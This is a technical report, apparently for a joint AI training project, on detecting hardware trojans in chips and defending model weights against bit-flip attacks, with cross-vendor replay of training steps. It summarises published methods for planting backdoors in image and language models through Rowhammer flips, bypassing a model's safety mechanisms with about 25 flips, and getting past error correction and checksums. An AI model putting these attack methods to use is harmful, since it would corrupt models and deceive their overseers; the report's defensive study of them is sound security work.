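In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to test whether sharper pictures would solve the problem. Their method records only the positions of the vias and builds a reference for each cell type from up to 50 examples, which removes most of the noise. It found all 24 swapped cells, including the three the original team had missed. On the 28 nm chip, false alarms for swapped cells fell from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. The two methods fail for different reasons, so C should use both.

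The perfect score depended partly on which cells the original team had swapped. The team had chosen replacements at random, and most cells look quite different from one another. An attacker would choose a replacement that looks the same. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm process that have different functions but identical via patterns. They also found one such pair at 40 nm, one at 90 nm, and a nearly identical pair at 65 nm. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. When the researchers tested their method on swaps within the identical pairs, it missed most or all of them.

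They then used look-alike cells to design the Ibex backdoor. The 65 nm version needs three swaps and the 28 nm version needs two, with no changes to the wiring. The swapped cells make the processor's privilege check always succeed, so every program runs with full rights. The backdoor has no trigger, so C could expose it by running a program that attempts a forbidden operation. Dorschel and colleagues expect that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

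Designers can prevent this attack by leaving the look-alike cells out of their designs. In the 28 nm version of Ibex, excluding nine cell types increased the area by only 0.013% and power use by only 0.022%. An attacker at the factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would not resemble any cell in the design. A has to exclude the cells before manufacture, so C should make this a condition of the order.

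The remedy covers only attackers who swap one standard cell for another from the same library, so it excludes dopant changes, for example. Dorschel and colleagues chose this restriction because they see no practical defence against a factory that can change anything. The microscope images show only the lowest layer, so they would probably miss a change confined to the wiring above it.

Smaller features may make the problem worse. Cells in the 28 nm library resembled one another more than those in the older libraries, even after the researchers averaged out the noise. They expect the trend to continue in newer processes, though they had only one library at 28 nm and none below it.

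### What a match with the layout proves

Both studies assume that the design was clean when it left the designer. They use the layout as the golden reference, so if A put a trojan in the design, the layout would contain it too and the chip would match. C would have the same problem with attestation, where a match shows only that the device runs what A published.

C also can't do the comparison without A's help, because a microscope shows only which cells are on the chip, and C needs the layout to know which cells should be there. Without the layout, C could still compare chips with one another, but, as with BMC firmware, this would miss a change that B made to all of them.

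A may be reluctant to hand over the full layout of its most valuable product. The comparison by Puschner and colleagues needs only the position and type of each cell, and they published reduced design files. A could give C a similar file that leaves out most of the wiring. C could then detect added and swapped cells without learning how A's circuits work.

With the full layout, C could check whether the chip matches it. If A left its trojan out of the layout, the chip would not match, provided the trojan changed something the microscope could see. If A supplied the true layout, the trojan would be in a file that C can study. A match lets C read the layout instead of the chip, much as diverse double-compiling lets C read source code instead of an executable. But a layout is far harder to read than source code, and C would probably also need the circuit's description in Verilog and a way to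 prove that the layout matches it.

A should deposit a hash of the layout with the other members when it sends the file to B. Otherwise A could revise the file after a mismatch and claim that the chip had always matched the layout.

### How many chips to destroy

Inspectors can copy a BMC's flash chip and put the server back into service, but they can't reuse a chip they have ground down. C can therefore check only a sample. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, consider a batch of $N$ chips, of which $a$ contain a trojan. Suppose that inspectors destroy $t$ chips at random and always recognise an altered one. The chance that they find at least one is

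$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-a}{t}}{\binom{N}{t}} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{a}{N}\right)^t$$

The approximation holds when the sample is a small part of the batch. If 1% of the chips are altered, inspecting 300 gives

$$P \approx 1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

If only 10 chips in 100,000 are altered, inspecting 1,000 gives

$$P \approx 1-0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

So C would destroy more than three times as many chips for a less than 10% chance of finding an altered one. To reach 95%, it would have to destroy about 26,000, a quarter of the delivery. If only one chip were altered, C would have to destroy nearly the whole delivery, just as it would have to read nearly every BMC to find a single altered one.

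These figures also assume perfect inspection. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, inspecting 300 chips gives a 78% chance of finding one in the first example. If the trojan consists of look-alike cells, destroying more chips to inspect them may not help at all.

Sampling therefore works best against trojans that B has put into all or a large share of the chips. Altering only a few would add an expense for B. Factories print circuits by projecting light through patterned plates called masks, and Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) note in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that the altered chips would need a separate mask. That expense might deter a criminal, but a state that wanted to compromise a joint training project could probably afford it. A few altered chips could be enough, since one compromised host processor might give an attacker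 access to the checkpoints.

C has to choose the sample itself after delivery, using a random procedure the states have agreed on. Otherwise, B could supply clean chips for inspection.

### From one square millimetre to an accelerator

The largest chip that Puschner and colleagues inspected had about 1.5 million cells. A cell typically contains two to a few dozen transistors, so the chip probably had no more than a few tens of millions. Current accelerators have many billions of transistors and much smaller features.

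The microscope took 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to image an accelerator of 800 square millimetres, and roughly a thousand years to image a sample of 300. Smaller features require finer images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. Purpose-built microscopes should be much faster than this one, and C could run many at once, but C would need an enormous improvement to inspect hundreds of whole accelerators.

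The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the chip. The best method raised 91 false alarms for swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. At the same rate, an accelerator with a billion cells would produce about 62,000, and someone would have to look at each one. Nobody has shown that either method works at the feature sizes of current accelerators.

### Methods that leave the chip working

Non-destructive methods could in principle check every chip, which would remove the sampling problem, but most resolve less detail than an electron microscope. The table's figures for electrical and magnetic measurements come from Ashok and colleagues, and its figures for laser probing come from *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021).

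| Method | Finest detail | Speed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray imaging | Nanometres | Limited by scarce time at a synchrotron | Transport to the synchrotron |
| Infrared camera | About 1 µm | Quick | A clear view of the chip's back |
| Laser probing | About 1 µm, or 0.25 µm with a special lens | 2 to 5 milliseconds per pixel | The chip's back, its power supply and a clean reference |
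| Magnetic imaging | 5 to 10 µm | 1 to 5 minutes for a square 3.7 mm wide | An opened package |
| Electromagnetic probe | 60 µm | One point at a time | A position close to the chip |
| Power measurement | None, as it covers the whole chip | As long as the test program runs | The power supply |

X-ray imaging comes closest to replacing the electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution versions so far need a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces intense X-rays from circulating electrons. C could use one to check a few suspicious chips, but hardly a whole delivery.

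Infrared inspection is much simpler, because silicon is transparent to some infrared light. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang proposed a method called IRIS for imaging a chip through its back while the chip is still on its board. IRIS could show C whether a large block of circuitry is missing, extra or in the wrong place. It would miss swapped cells or a single added gate, because it can't resolve individual transistors.

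Laser probing shows more. Krachenfels and colleagues stopped a chip's clock, made its supply voltage rise and fall slightly, and scanned its back with a focused beam. Transistors that are on reflect this light differently from those that are off, so a trojan can show up even while it is inactive. On programmable chips with 28 nm and 20 nm features, they detected changes as small as one bit in the configuration of a logic element. This worked with a beam wider than a transistor because the scanner moves in much smaller steps, so neighbouring pixels overlap.

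These experiments compared each chip with a snapshot of the same design from before the tampering. For a chip with fixed circuits, Krachenfels and colleagues suggest overlaying the image on the layout instead. They argue that this should reveal A2's capacitor and changes in dopants, but they didn't test it on either. Changes confined to the metal wiring could still go undetected.

The method would also be slow and awkward on an accelerator. Inspectors taking a reading every 0.25 µm, at 3.3 milliseconds each, would need about 16 months to scan 800 square millimetres. On the test boards, the researchers had to remove capacitors that smoothed the supply voltage. A chipmaker might also object, since the technique can extract secret keys from chips.

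Magnetic imaging is fast enough for much larger samples. Ashok and colleagues placed a diamond on an opened programmable chip and used defects in the diamond to map the magnetic fields of the currents below. Software then grouped the images without labels showing which chips were clean. At the speed they report, imaging 800 square millimetres would take one to five hours, though they repeated each measurement many times in the experiment.

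The smallest trigger they detected took up 0.5% of the circuit's logic. If the same limit applied to a chip with 100 billion transistors, a trojan of 500 million transistors could escape detection, whereas A2 needs only one extra gate. The limit may not scale in proportion to chip size, but the gap is huge. Even on the small test circuits, the software missed an average of 37% of the measurements from altered chips, and about 10% for the larger trojans.

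Power measurements have no spatial detail, so normal differences between chips can hide a small trojan's consumption. C should use power and magnetic measurements mainly to decide which chips to destroy. Ashok and colleagues propose measuring many chips, grouping those with similar readings, and taking apart one from each group. This improves on blind sampling if the trojan is large enough to affect the readings. Otherwise, the altered chips will be grouped with clean ones.

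### Setting off trojans in bought processors

C could also run programs meant to activate a trojan, which requires neither the layout nor special equipment. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for a processor that the buyer cannot see inside. The method starts from an open processor design that uses the same or similar instructions. It uses simulations to find rare internal events, such as a particular combination of memory errors, because an attacker is likely to use rare events as triggers. A language model then writes programs to cause those events and revises any that fail.

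Hasan and colleagues ran the programs on simulations of two other open processors, which stood in for bought chips. In both, the programs set off more than 80% of the rarest events, meaning signals that were active or changing at most 5% of the time. An attacker can choose a far rarer trigger, or one that requires several events in a particular order. In one of the processors, the programs set off between about 60% and nearly 100% of such sequences, depending on the part of the processor.

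Even if the test sets off a trojan, C will notice only if the effect is visible. A chip that leaks a key may still give every correct answer. The test also needs a comparable open design. C might find one for a host processor, but A's accelerators are likely to have undocumented instructions and many circuits with no public equivalent. Hasan and colleagues did not test any physical chips.

Wu and colleagues' TPAD design keeps looking for trojans after delivery. It adds circuits that check the chip's results while it works, using settings kept secret from the factory. These circuits added 7.4% to the area of a specialised circuit that computes Fourier transforms, but 114% to 165% to the area of a general processor. TPAD does not catch a trojan that leaks data through power use without changing any results. It also requires an honest designer, so A could use it to protect the project against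 B, but it would not protect C against A.

### Where to use the microscope

C can reduce the work by inspecting only parts of each chip. On an accelerator, those would include the circuits that check firmware signatures, control access to memory and manage the test ports. If these took up 2% of an 800 square millimetre chip, imaging them at the speed of the 28 nm experiment would take 25 days instead of 3.4 years. An attacker who knew which circuits C inspects could put a trojan elsewhere, so C should also inspect some randomly chosen areas and keep them secret until B has delivered the chips.

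Accelerators also contain many copies of the same processing unit, which inspectors can compare with one another even without the layout. Such a comparison would reveal a change to one copy but not a change to all of them.

BMC chips are better targets for complete inspection than accelerators because they are much smaller and usually come from older processes, closer to the ones that Puschner and colleagues tested. The BMC is also first on C's list of priorities, and rebuilding its firmware doesn't check its circuits. To inspect the chip, C would need the layout from its designer, such as ASPEED, so the members should require it in the purchase contract.

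## Guarding memory against deliberate bit flips

Even a chip that matches its layout exactly will compute wrong answers if something changes the numbers in its memory. The smallest change is a bit flip, which turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Flips happen by accident in any large cluster, but an attacker can also cause them. Sometimes the attacker needs only an ordinary program that has no permission to write to the data it changes.

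### Why one bit can matter

FP16, a common 16-bit format for weights, uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent $E$, which sets the scale, and ten for the fraction $F$:

$$w = \pm\,2^{E-15}\left(1+\frac{F}{1024}\right)$$

In float16, a weight of 0.02 has a stored exponent of 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the exponent to 25 and the weight to $0.02 \times 2^{16}$, or about 1,311. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change the weight by less than 0.1%. In bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, flipping the first exponent bit multiplies a small weight by $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

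The top exponent bit of every FP16 number with magnitude below 2 is 0. Nearly all the weights in a model are that small, so an attacker has billions of suitable targets but must flip the bit from 0 to 1.

### How an attacker causes flips

Accelerators and host processors keep weights in DRAM, a kind of memory that stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory recharges every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits may flip before the next recharge, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that the most vulnerable bits on the A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card, flipped after about 12,300 reads. Memory makers have added circuits that recharge the neighbours of busy rows, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around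 them.

Changes in voltage or clock speed can cause timing errors. A circuit must finish computing its result within one clock cycle. A faster clock shortens the cycle and a lower voltage slows the transistors, so the chip may record a value before it is final. Some BMCs can change a server's voltage, so an attacker who controls one may not need to run a program on the accelerator. These errors are harder to aim at a particular weight, so the attack is more likely to cause a halt or general degradation than a behaviour the attacker chose.

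### Flips in a finished model

Early research looked for the few bits that would do the most damage if flipped. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) ranked the bits in each layer by how strongly they affected the model's error, tested the top candidates, flipped whichever one in the whole model did the most harm, and repeated the search. *TBT* (2019), by the same researchers, instead used bit flips to make a model misclassify images containing a trigger. Flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in an image classifier made it put 92% of those images into the attacker's chosen class.

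Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, pointed out that such attacks had been simulated in software and were often unrealistic on hardware. They carried one out in real memory. Flipping 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a small classifier gave them a trigger that worked 92% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 89%. In 2025 Li, Meng and colleagues, in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flips to one with an attack called OneFlip.

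Language models are vulnerable too. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen flip cut several models' accuracy to nearly zero. Users would soon notice a model that produces nonsense, so *SilentStriker* (2025) used about 50 flips to make the answers worse while keeping the text fluent. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that bypassed a model's safety mechanisms with no more than about 25 flips. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) points out that a drop in accuracy does not fully describe what a flip does, so C might not catch such changes with a benchmark.

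Much of this work on language models is about finding the critical bits, but flipping those exact bits in real memory is a separate problem. Only some cells in a memory chip are vulnerable, and they differ from chip to chip. Hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't mean to change. *ROBBIN* (2026) warns that, for these reasons, a backdoor that works on one device may fail completely on another. *BridgeHammer* (2026) instead designs each backdoor around the flips that one particular memory chip can produce. That would suit an attacker with long access to a single machine better than one who wants to attack thousands.

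### Graphics memory

Until 2025, nearly all of this research used the main memory of ordinary computers. The GPUHammer attack was the first on the separate memory of a graphics card, and it produced only eight flips in the four sections of memory the researchers tested. They used four of those flips against five image classifiers. The two flips in the top exponent bit ruined all five models, while the two in the fraction had almost no effect.

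*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the tables that record which parts of the card's memory each program may use. By corrupting an entry, the attacking program gained access to everyone else's data on the card. The program then changed one instruction in the running copy of NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, without changing any weights.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four cards, compared with GPUHammer's 16. This was enough to defeat error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence.

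| Attack | Target | Memory | Flips | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip, by Li and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | DDR3 and DDR4 main memory | 1 | A program on the same machine, and the model's weights | Trigger works 99.6% of the time on average |
| GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues | Five finished image classifiers | GDDR6 graphics memory, error correction off | 1 | A program that shares the card | Accuracy falls from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less |
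| GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues | Library code in the card's memory | GDDR6, error correction off | Flips in the memory tables | A program that shares the card | Accuracy falls from as much as 80% to 0% |
| GPUThor, by Lin and colleagues | The host computer | GDDR6, error correction on | 2 or 3 within 16 bytes | A program with the card to itself | Full control of the host |

Large training runs mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory. GPUHammer and GPUThor produced no flips on the cards with this memory that the researchers tested, which is encouraging for C but doesn't prove that the memory is safe. High-bandwidth memory corrects single flips inside the chip, so testers may not see them. Laboratory equipment has also produced flips in HBM2, an older generation, after about 20,000 reads of a row. NVIDIA's security notice, as the GPUBreach paper describes it, suggests that several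 generations of its cards may be vulnerable, up to and including Blackwell, the generation in the GB300 rack.

### Flips during training

A flip in a finished model disappears when somebody reloads the weights from a clean file. During training, a flip may disappear sooner or become permanent, depending partly on which copy of the weights it hits. Many training systems keep a precise 32-bit master copy and make a new 16-bit working copy from it each step. A flip in the working copy lasts at most one step, although the wrong corrections it causes go into the master copy. A flip in the master copy stays until later corrections undo it.

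Whether a change lasts also depends on its size. If each correction moves a weight by about 0.0001, training could reverse a change of 0.01 in a hundred steps. Bringing a weight of 1,311 back to normal would take about 13 million steps, but a change that large would probably disrupt the run enough that the staff would go back to a saved copy. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore needs changes that training won't reverse and that won't severely disrupt the run.

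Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVenom*, showed that this is possible on a small scale. They attacked fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further for a new task. They ran an ordinary program on the victim's computer, knew which public model the victim had started from, and had 5% of the victim's new data. They did not know the model's exact weights at any moment, so they practised on their own copies of the model and looked for flips that worked on all of them.

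Training began to erase the backdoor soon after the first flips, so the researchers restored it several times by flipping one or two more bits. They needed 11 to 49 flips in all, in DDR3 and DDR4 main memory. The trigger worked 97.8% of the time on average, and accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. On two of the models, further training on clean data lowered the trigger's success rate by only 1.3%.

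These results have limits. The trigger worked on one of the models 38% of the time without any flips, so the flips account for only part of the attack's success. On another model, the success rate fell to 58% when the victim used a different training method and step size. The researchers also tested the attack on a graphics card, but changed the bits through software rather than by attacking the card's memory.

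*WBP*, a follow-up by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, describes an attack in which the attacker no longer needs to know the victim's task, but can only make the model give a wrong answer, without choosing which one. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) had earlier studied flips in the intermediate results that a model computes during training.

There is good evidence that a few flips can change a finished model, including language models with billions of weights, and that attackers can cause such flips in several kinds of real memory. The evidence that flips during training can leave lasting backdoors comes from image models with at most hundreds of millions of weights, and the two attacks that show a lasting effect both concern fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have created a lasting backdoor this way while training a large language model from scratch. That would be harder for an outsider, who has no public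 starting point to practise on, than for a project member with access to the checkpoints.

### Accidental faults in training

Faulty hardware also corrupts training without any attacker. Engineers use the term silent data corruption for cases where hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models listed silent data corruption among the causes of interruptions to the company's largest training run.

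*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) is the first detailed study of real cases. The researchers trained models on machines that an operator's monitoring had flagged as unhealthy. Silent data corruption usually comes from hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use.

In two studies from 2026, researchers deliberately inserted faults to study their effects. Altenbernd and Wiesner, in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, did so while training language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused brief jumps in the model's error, while others left the weights permanently different from those of a run without faults. They could limit the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step.

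In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues studied which calculations are most sensitive to faults. While the model was making predictions, the lasting harm came from faults in the attention calculation, which determines how much each word influences the others. While the model was computing corrections, the location of a fault mattered less than the size of the numbers involved. Their protection added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time of two models with about a billion weights or fewer.

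These methods protect C against harmful accidents, but they work by detecting disturbances in training, which a careful attacker would avoid causing. Nobody appears to have tested them against an attack like DeepVenom.

### Telling an attack from a fault

A single deliberate flip could easily pass as an accident. An implant with a rare trigger would also behave much like a hidden defect, because both cause errors only under particular conditions. C is more likely to recognise an attack from a pattern of many errors.

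Position is one clue. An accidental flip in a 16-bit weight has roughly a one in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. If C found five independent flips and all of them had hit that bit, the odds of this happening by chance would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{16}\right)^5 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

C needs the exact position of every flip to use this test, but an ordinary error counter gives only a total. An attacker could also avoid the pattern by flipping bits that have smaller effects.

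The error rate can also reveal an attack. On the A6000 with error correction on, the GPUThor attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the card unusable until somebody reset it. Staff would notice that quickly. But the researchers also found a slower way to locate useful flips that avoids these errors, and it took only four days.

C can also move the affected job to another accelerator. A hardware defect stays with the old accelerator, so if the errors continue on the new one, the job's software is the most likely cause. The test is less useful if every accelerator contains the same implant. Whatever the cause, C should have the project return to a clean checkpoint and repeat the affected steps, even without proof that the errors were deliberate.

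### What the defences cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common arrangement adds 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data. It can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but if three or more flip, it may correct the wrong bit and deliver bad data without warning. On the A6000, error correction takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%.

Error correction is well worth having, because it stops most accidental flips and the earlier attacks on graphics cards. The GPUThor attack got past it in two ways. One used three flips together. The other used two, which the card detected, but the attacker's program kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped it. Stronger codes would help, but they would use more memory and slow the card further. Error correction also can't detect a mistake in the arithmetic, because the memory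 stores a wrong result with valid check bits.

Checksums protect weights more directly. Researchers have proposed several schemes for finished models, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) lists some of them, such as HASHTAG, which checks hash signatures while a model is in use. During training, C needs a checksum that it can renew at every step. One option is to treat the bits of each weight as a whole number $b_i$ and compute

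$$s = \sum_i r_i b_i \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime number and the $r_i$ are secret random numbers. Someone who doesn't know the secret numbers has only a one in $p$ chance of making a change that leaves $s$ the same. The system would record $s$ after each update and check it just before the next one. If an accelerator holds 100 gigabytes of weights and can read 8 terabytes a second, the two passes take at least 25 milliseconds, or 0.25% of a ten-second training step.

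This check would miss flips in the corrections, in intermediate results and in program code. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that degraded models by flipping one bit in running code. Existing defences missed it because they checked only the model. C should therefore also check each kernel's code in the accelerator's memory. This code is much smaller than the weights and doesn't change from step to step.

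A large run often has several groups of accelerators that hold the same weights and work on different batches. If every group applies the same averaged correction in the same way, their weights should stay identical, so C can compare checksums with no tolerance for rounding. Sending the checksums adds negligible network traffic. The comparison misses an error that enters before the groups average their corrections, since every group then makes the same wrong update. It also doesn't work if the run spreads a single copy of the weights over all its accelerators.

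DeepVenom tested a simpler defence that keeps each weight within its layer's initial range. On two models, this cut the attack's average success rate to about 40%. When the attacker planned for the limit, the rate rose above 90% again, but the attack needed about three times as many flips.

Keeping fault logs takes almost no resources, and a sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal hammering. But the counter on the cards in the GPUThor study became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped rising. C should copy the counts to its own machine often and investigate any that stop changing.

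The project can also keep attackers' programs away from the memory. All the attacks in the table need a program on the same machine, so the members should not run anyone's unreviewed programs on the training servers. This makes the servers less flexible to use and may leave them idle some of the time.

### Checks that a maker controls

Rowhammer is most useful to someone with little access, such as a member that is only allowed to submit jobs. A supplier of drivers or chips has easier options. A's driver could overwrite weights directly, and whoever designs the memory controller (the circuit that moves data between the accelerator and its memory) could build in an implant that does the same.

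Error correction would not stop such an implant, because the controller usually computes the check bits when it writes data and verifies them when it reads. The controller could change a weight before computing the check bits or after verifying them, and the memory would report no error. In high-bandwidth memory, the memory maker's circuits also correct errors inside the chip, so the maker could hide flips or cause them. The error counts reach C through A's firmware and driver, which could leave some errors out.

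A checksum that runs on the accelerator has a similar weakness. The controller could supply the correct weights to the checksum and altered ones to the matrix multiplication, much like the accelerator trojan by Warnecke and colleagues. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this against a memory checksum, but a maker would not need a new physical effect to do it.

The checkpoint hashes that C keeps as a defence against the BMC detect only changes made between a save and the next load. To check whether the accelerators used the right weights during training, C has to repeat some of the steps on hardware from a different maker.

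## Cross-checking a training run on rival accelerators

C can repeat selected training steps on accelerators from a different designer and compare the results with those of the original run. An implant in A's chips, firmware or kernels would escape this check only if an implant on the other platform produced the same wrong numbers, and two rivals are unlikely to share an implant. In the running example only A designs accelerators, so C would have to buy the second platform from outside the project, or the project would have to include another member that designs its own.

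### Repeating a step

The members have to prepare for these checks before training starts:

1. They agree on the model, the training program, the order of the data and the seeds for all random numbers.
2. During the run, A's cluster saves checkpoints and sends every member a hash of its state after each step. The state includes the weights and the running averages that the optimizer (the routine that applies each correction) keeps for every weight.
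3. After the hashes arrive, C picks steps at random.
4. C loads a checkpoint from before each chosen step, confirms its hash, and repeats the work on the rival accelerators with the same data and random numbers.
5. C compares its result with the one from A's cluster.

If A knew C's choice in advance, it could run those steps honestly and alter the others. C also has to check that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, because otherwise somebody could change the weights between steps.

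*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run that follows most of this procedure. The team trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 NVIDIA H100 accelerators and released all the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. Ordinary data loaders produce different batches when the number of machines changes, so the team derived one fixed sequence of text from the seed and the list of data files. To replay a step on one device, their tool works through each accelerator's share in turn and adds up the results in the same order as the cluster did. Hashing took about 6 of the 28 seconds in each step because it ran on the host processors. The team expects to remove nearly all of that time by hashing on the accelerators.

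A mismatch doesn't show which platform is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to settle this. The two sides compare hashes to find the first step on which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. If at least one side is honest, the referee will identify it. C and A could ask another member to referee, using plain code on an ordinary processor. Silent data corruption can also cause a mismatch, so C should repeat the step on another chip before accusing anyone.

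### How vendors' results differ

Machines from two vendors will usually fail a bit-for-bit comparison even if nobody has tampered with them, because they add long sums in different orders. The members could agree on one order, but the circuits fix part of it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how the matrix circuits of NVIDIA's A100 add eight products to a running total at once. They line up the numbers in a window 26 bits wide and drop any bits that fall outside it. Other vendors round these intermediate results differently, so adding in the same order can still give different bits.

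Smaller differences come from other operations. NVIDIA's circuits approximate exponentials and square roots, and the results can differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last digit. Some programs multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once, while others use two instructions and round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default.

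Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, measured the combined effect. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a public model with 8 billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same data, but each used its vendor's usual libraries. The training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, differed from the first step. On educational web pages, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13.34%. On source code, the figures were 1.19% and 20.10%. These differences had up to 200 steps to grow, so rechecking one step from a shared checkpoint should give much closer agreement.

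Two platforms can also get different starting weights from the same random seed. PyTorch's generator, Philox, gives the same raw sequence on different chips, but PyTorch divides the work among parallel workers, and their number depends on the chip. Kasanmascheff gives an example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in a list of weights, but with 40 workers, the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by computing each random number directly from the seed and its position in the list.

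### Hardware traces in the starting weights

This dependence on the number of workers led to a widely reported claim in November 2026 that a model's weights reveal which type of accelerator trained the model. The primary source is a report by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs. The report came out on 12 November, according to *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026).

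Training leaves some weights almost untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduce these leftover values. In six models from four Chinese developers, he found patterns that match NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he then ran PyTorch on a physical B300, which reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. An older H100 reproduced none of them, but it did reproduce the leftover values in the earlier DeepSeek-V3. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, adds that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

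The evidence for the physical match is strong, but the evidence for the conclusions drawn from it is weaker. DePue also showed that AMD's MI300X produces the same layout when only 148 or 152 of its 304 computing units are active. He ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. A developer could also create the starting weights on one machine and train on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the report's statement that the trace "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

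The trace is more useful to outsiders who have only a finished model than to C, because C can recompute the starting weights from the agreed seed. If the members tie each random number to its position, the trace disappears. Losing it is worthwhile, because C then gets the same starting weights on any platform.

### Accepting a tolerance

C's cheapest option is to let A's cluster run normally and accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation, using both a theoretical bound on rounding error and the differences measured on typical inputs. It doesn't carry the limits through the whole network, which would be impractical for a deep model. C would have to test one operation at a time, with the same inputs on both platforms, so the project would have to save or recreate those inputs. C would also need A's full result for each checked step, because a hash can't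 show that two results are nearly equal.

Tolerances may have to widen as training moves to narrower number formats. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model over four accelerators instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted words changed in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in bfloat16.

Any tolerance for numerical differences between runs could let an attacker hide small changes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies in which researchers forged training records for checkers that accept approximate matches. Chen and colleagues' compiler backdoors needed differences of no more than a millionth.

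Small deviations can also accumulate. Suppose that honest rounding changes a weight by about $\sigma$ per step in random directions, while an implant adds a steady bias $b$. Over $T$ steps, leaving aside how training reacts, the totals are roughly

$$\text{honest rounding: } \sigma\sqrt{T} \qquad\qquad \text{implant: } bT$$

If $T = 100{,}000$ and $b = \sigma/10$, honest rounding moves the weight by about $316\sigma$ and the implant by $10{,}000\sigma$. C's rechecks would each show a shift only a tenth the size of the usual rounding difference, because each starts from A's own checkpoint, which already contains the earlier drift. Later training would correct some of the drift, but perhaps not a change that has no effect on ordinary text.

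C could average the differences over many rechecks. After 900 of them, the random part would shrink to $\sigma/30$, and a bias of $\sigma/10$ would stand out in a weight that C already suspected. But in a search through a trillion weights, chance alone would produce billions of deviations that large. Honest hardware can also have a steady bias. The A100's circuits drop surplus bits instead of rounding to the nearest number, so C would first have to measure an honest chip's bias.

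### Recording rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences by training in a higher precision than the model needs, such as 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and rounding after every layer. The two platforms' results differ only in the last few digits, so they nearly always round to the same number. Occasionally a result falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one platform rounds up and the other rounds down. The original machine logs how it rounded such results, and the checker rounds them the same way.

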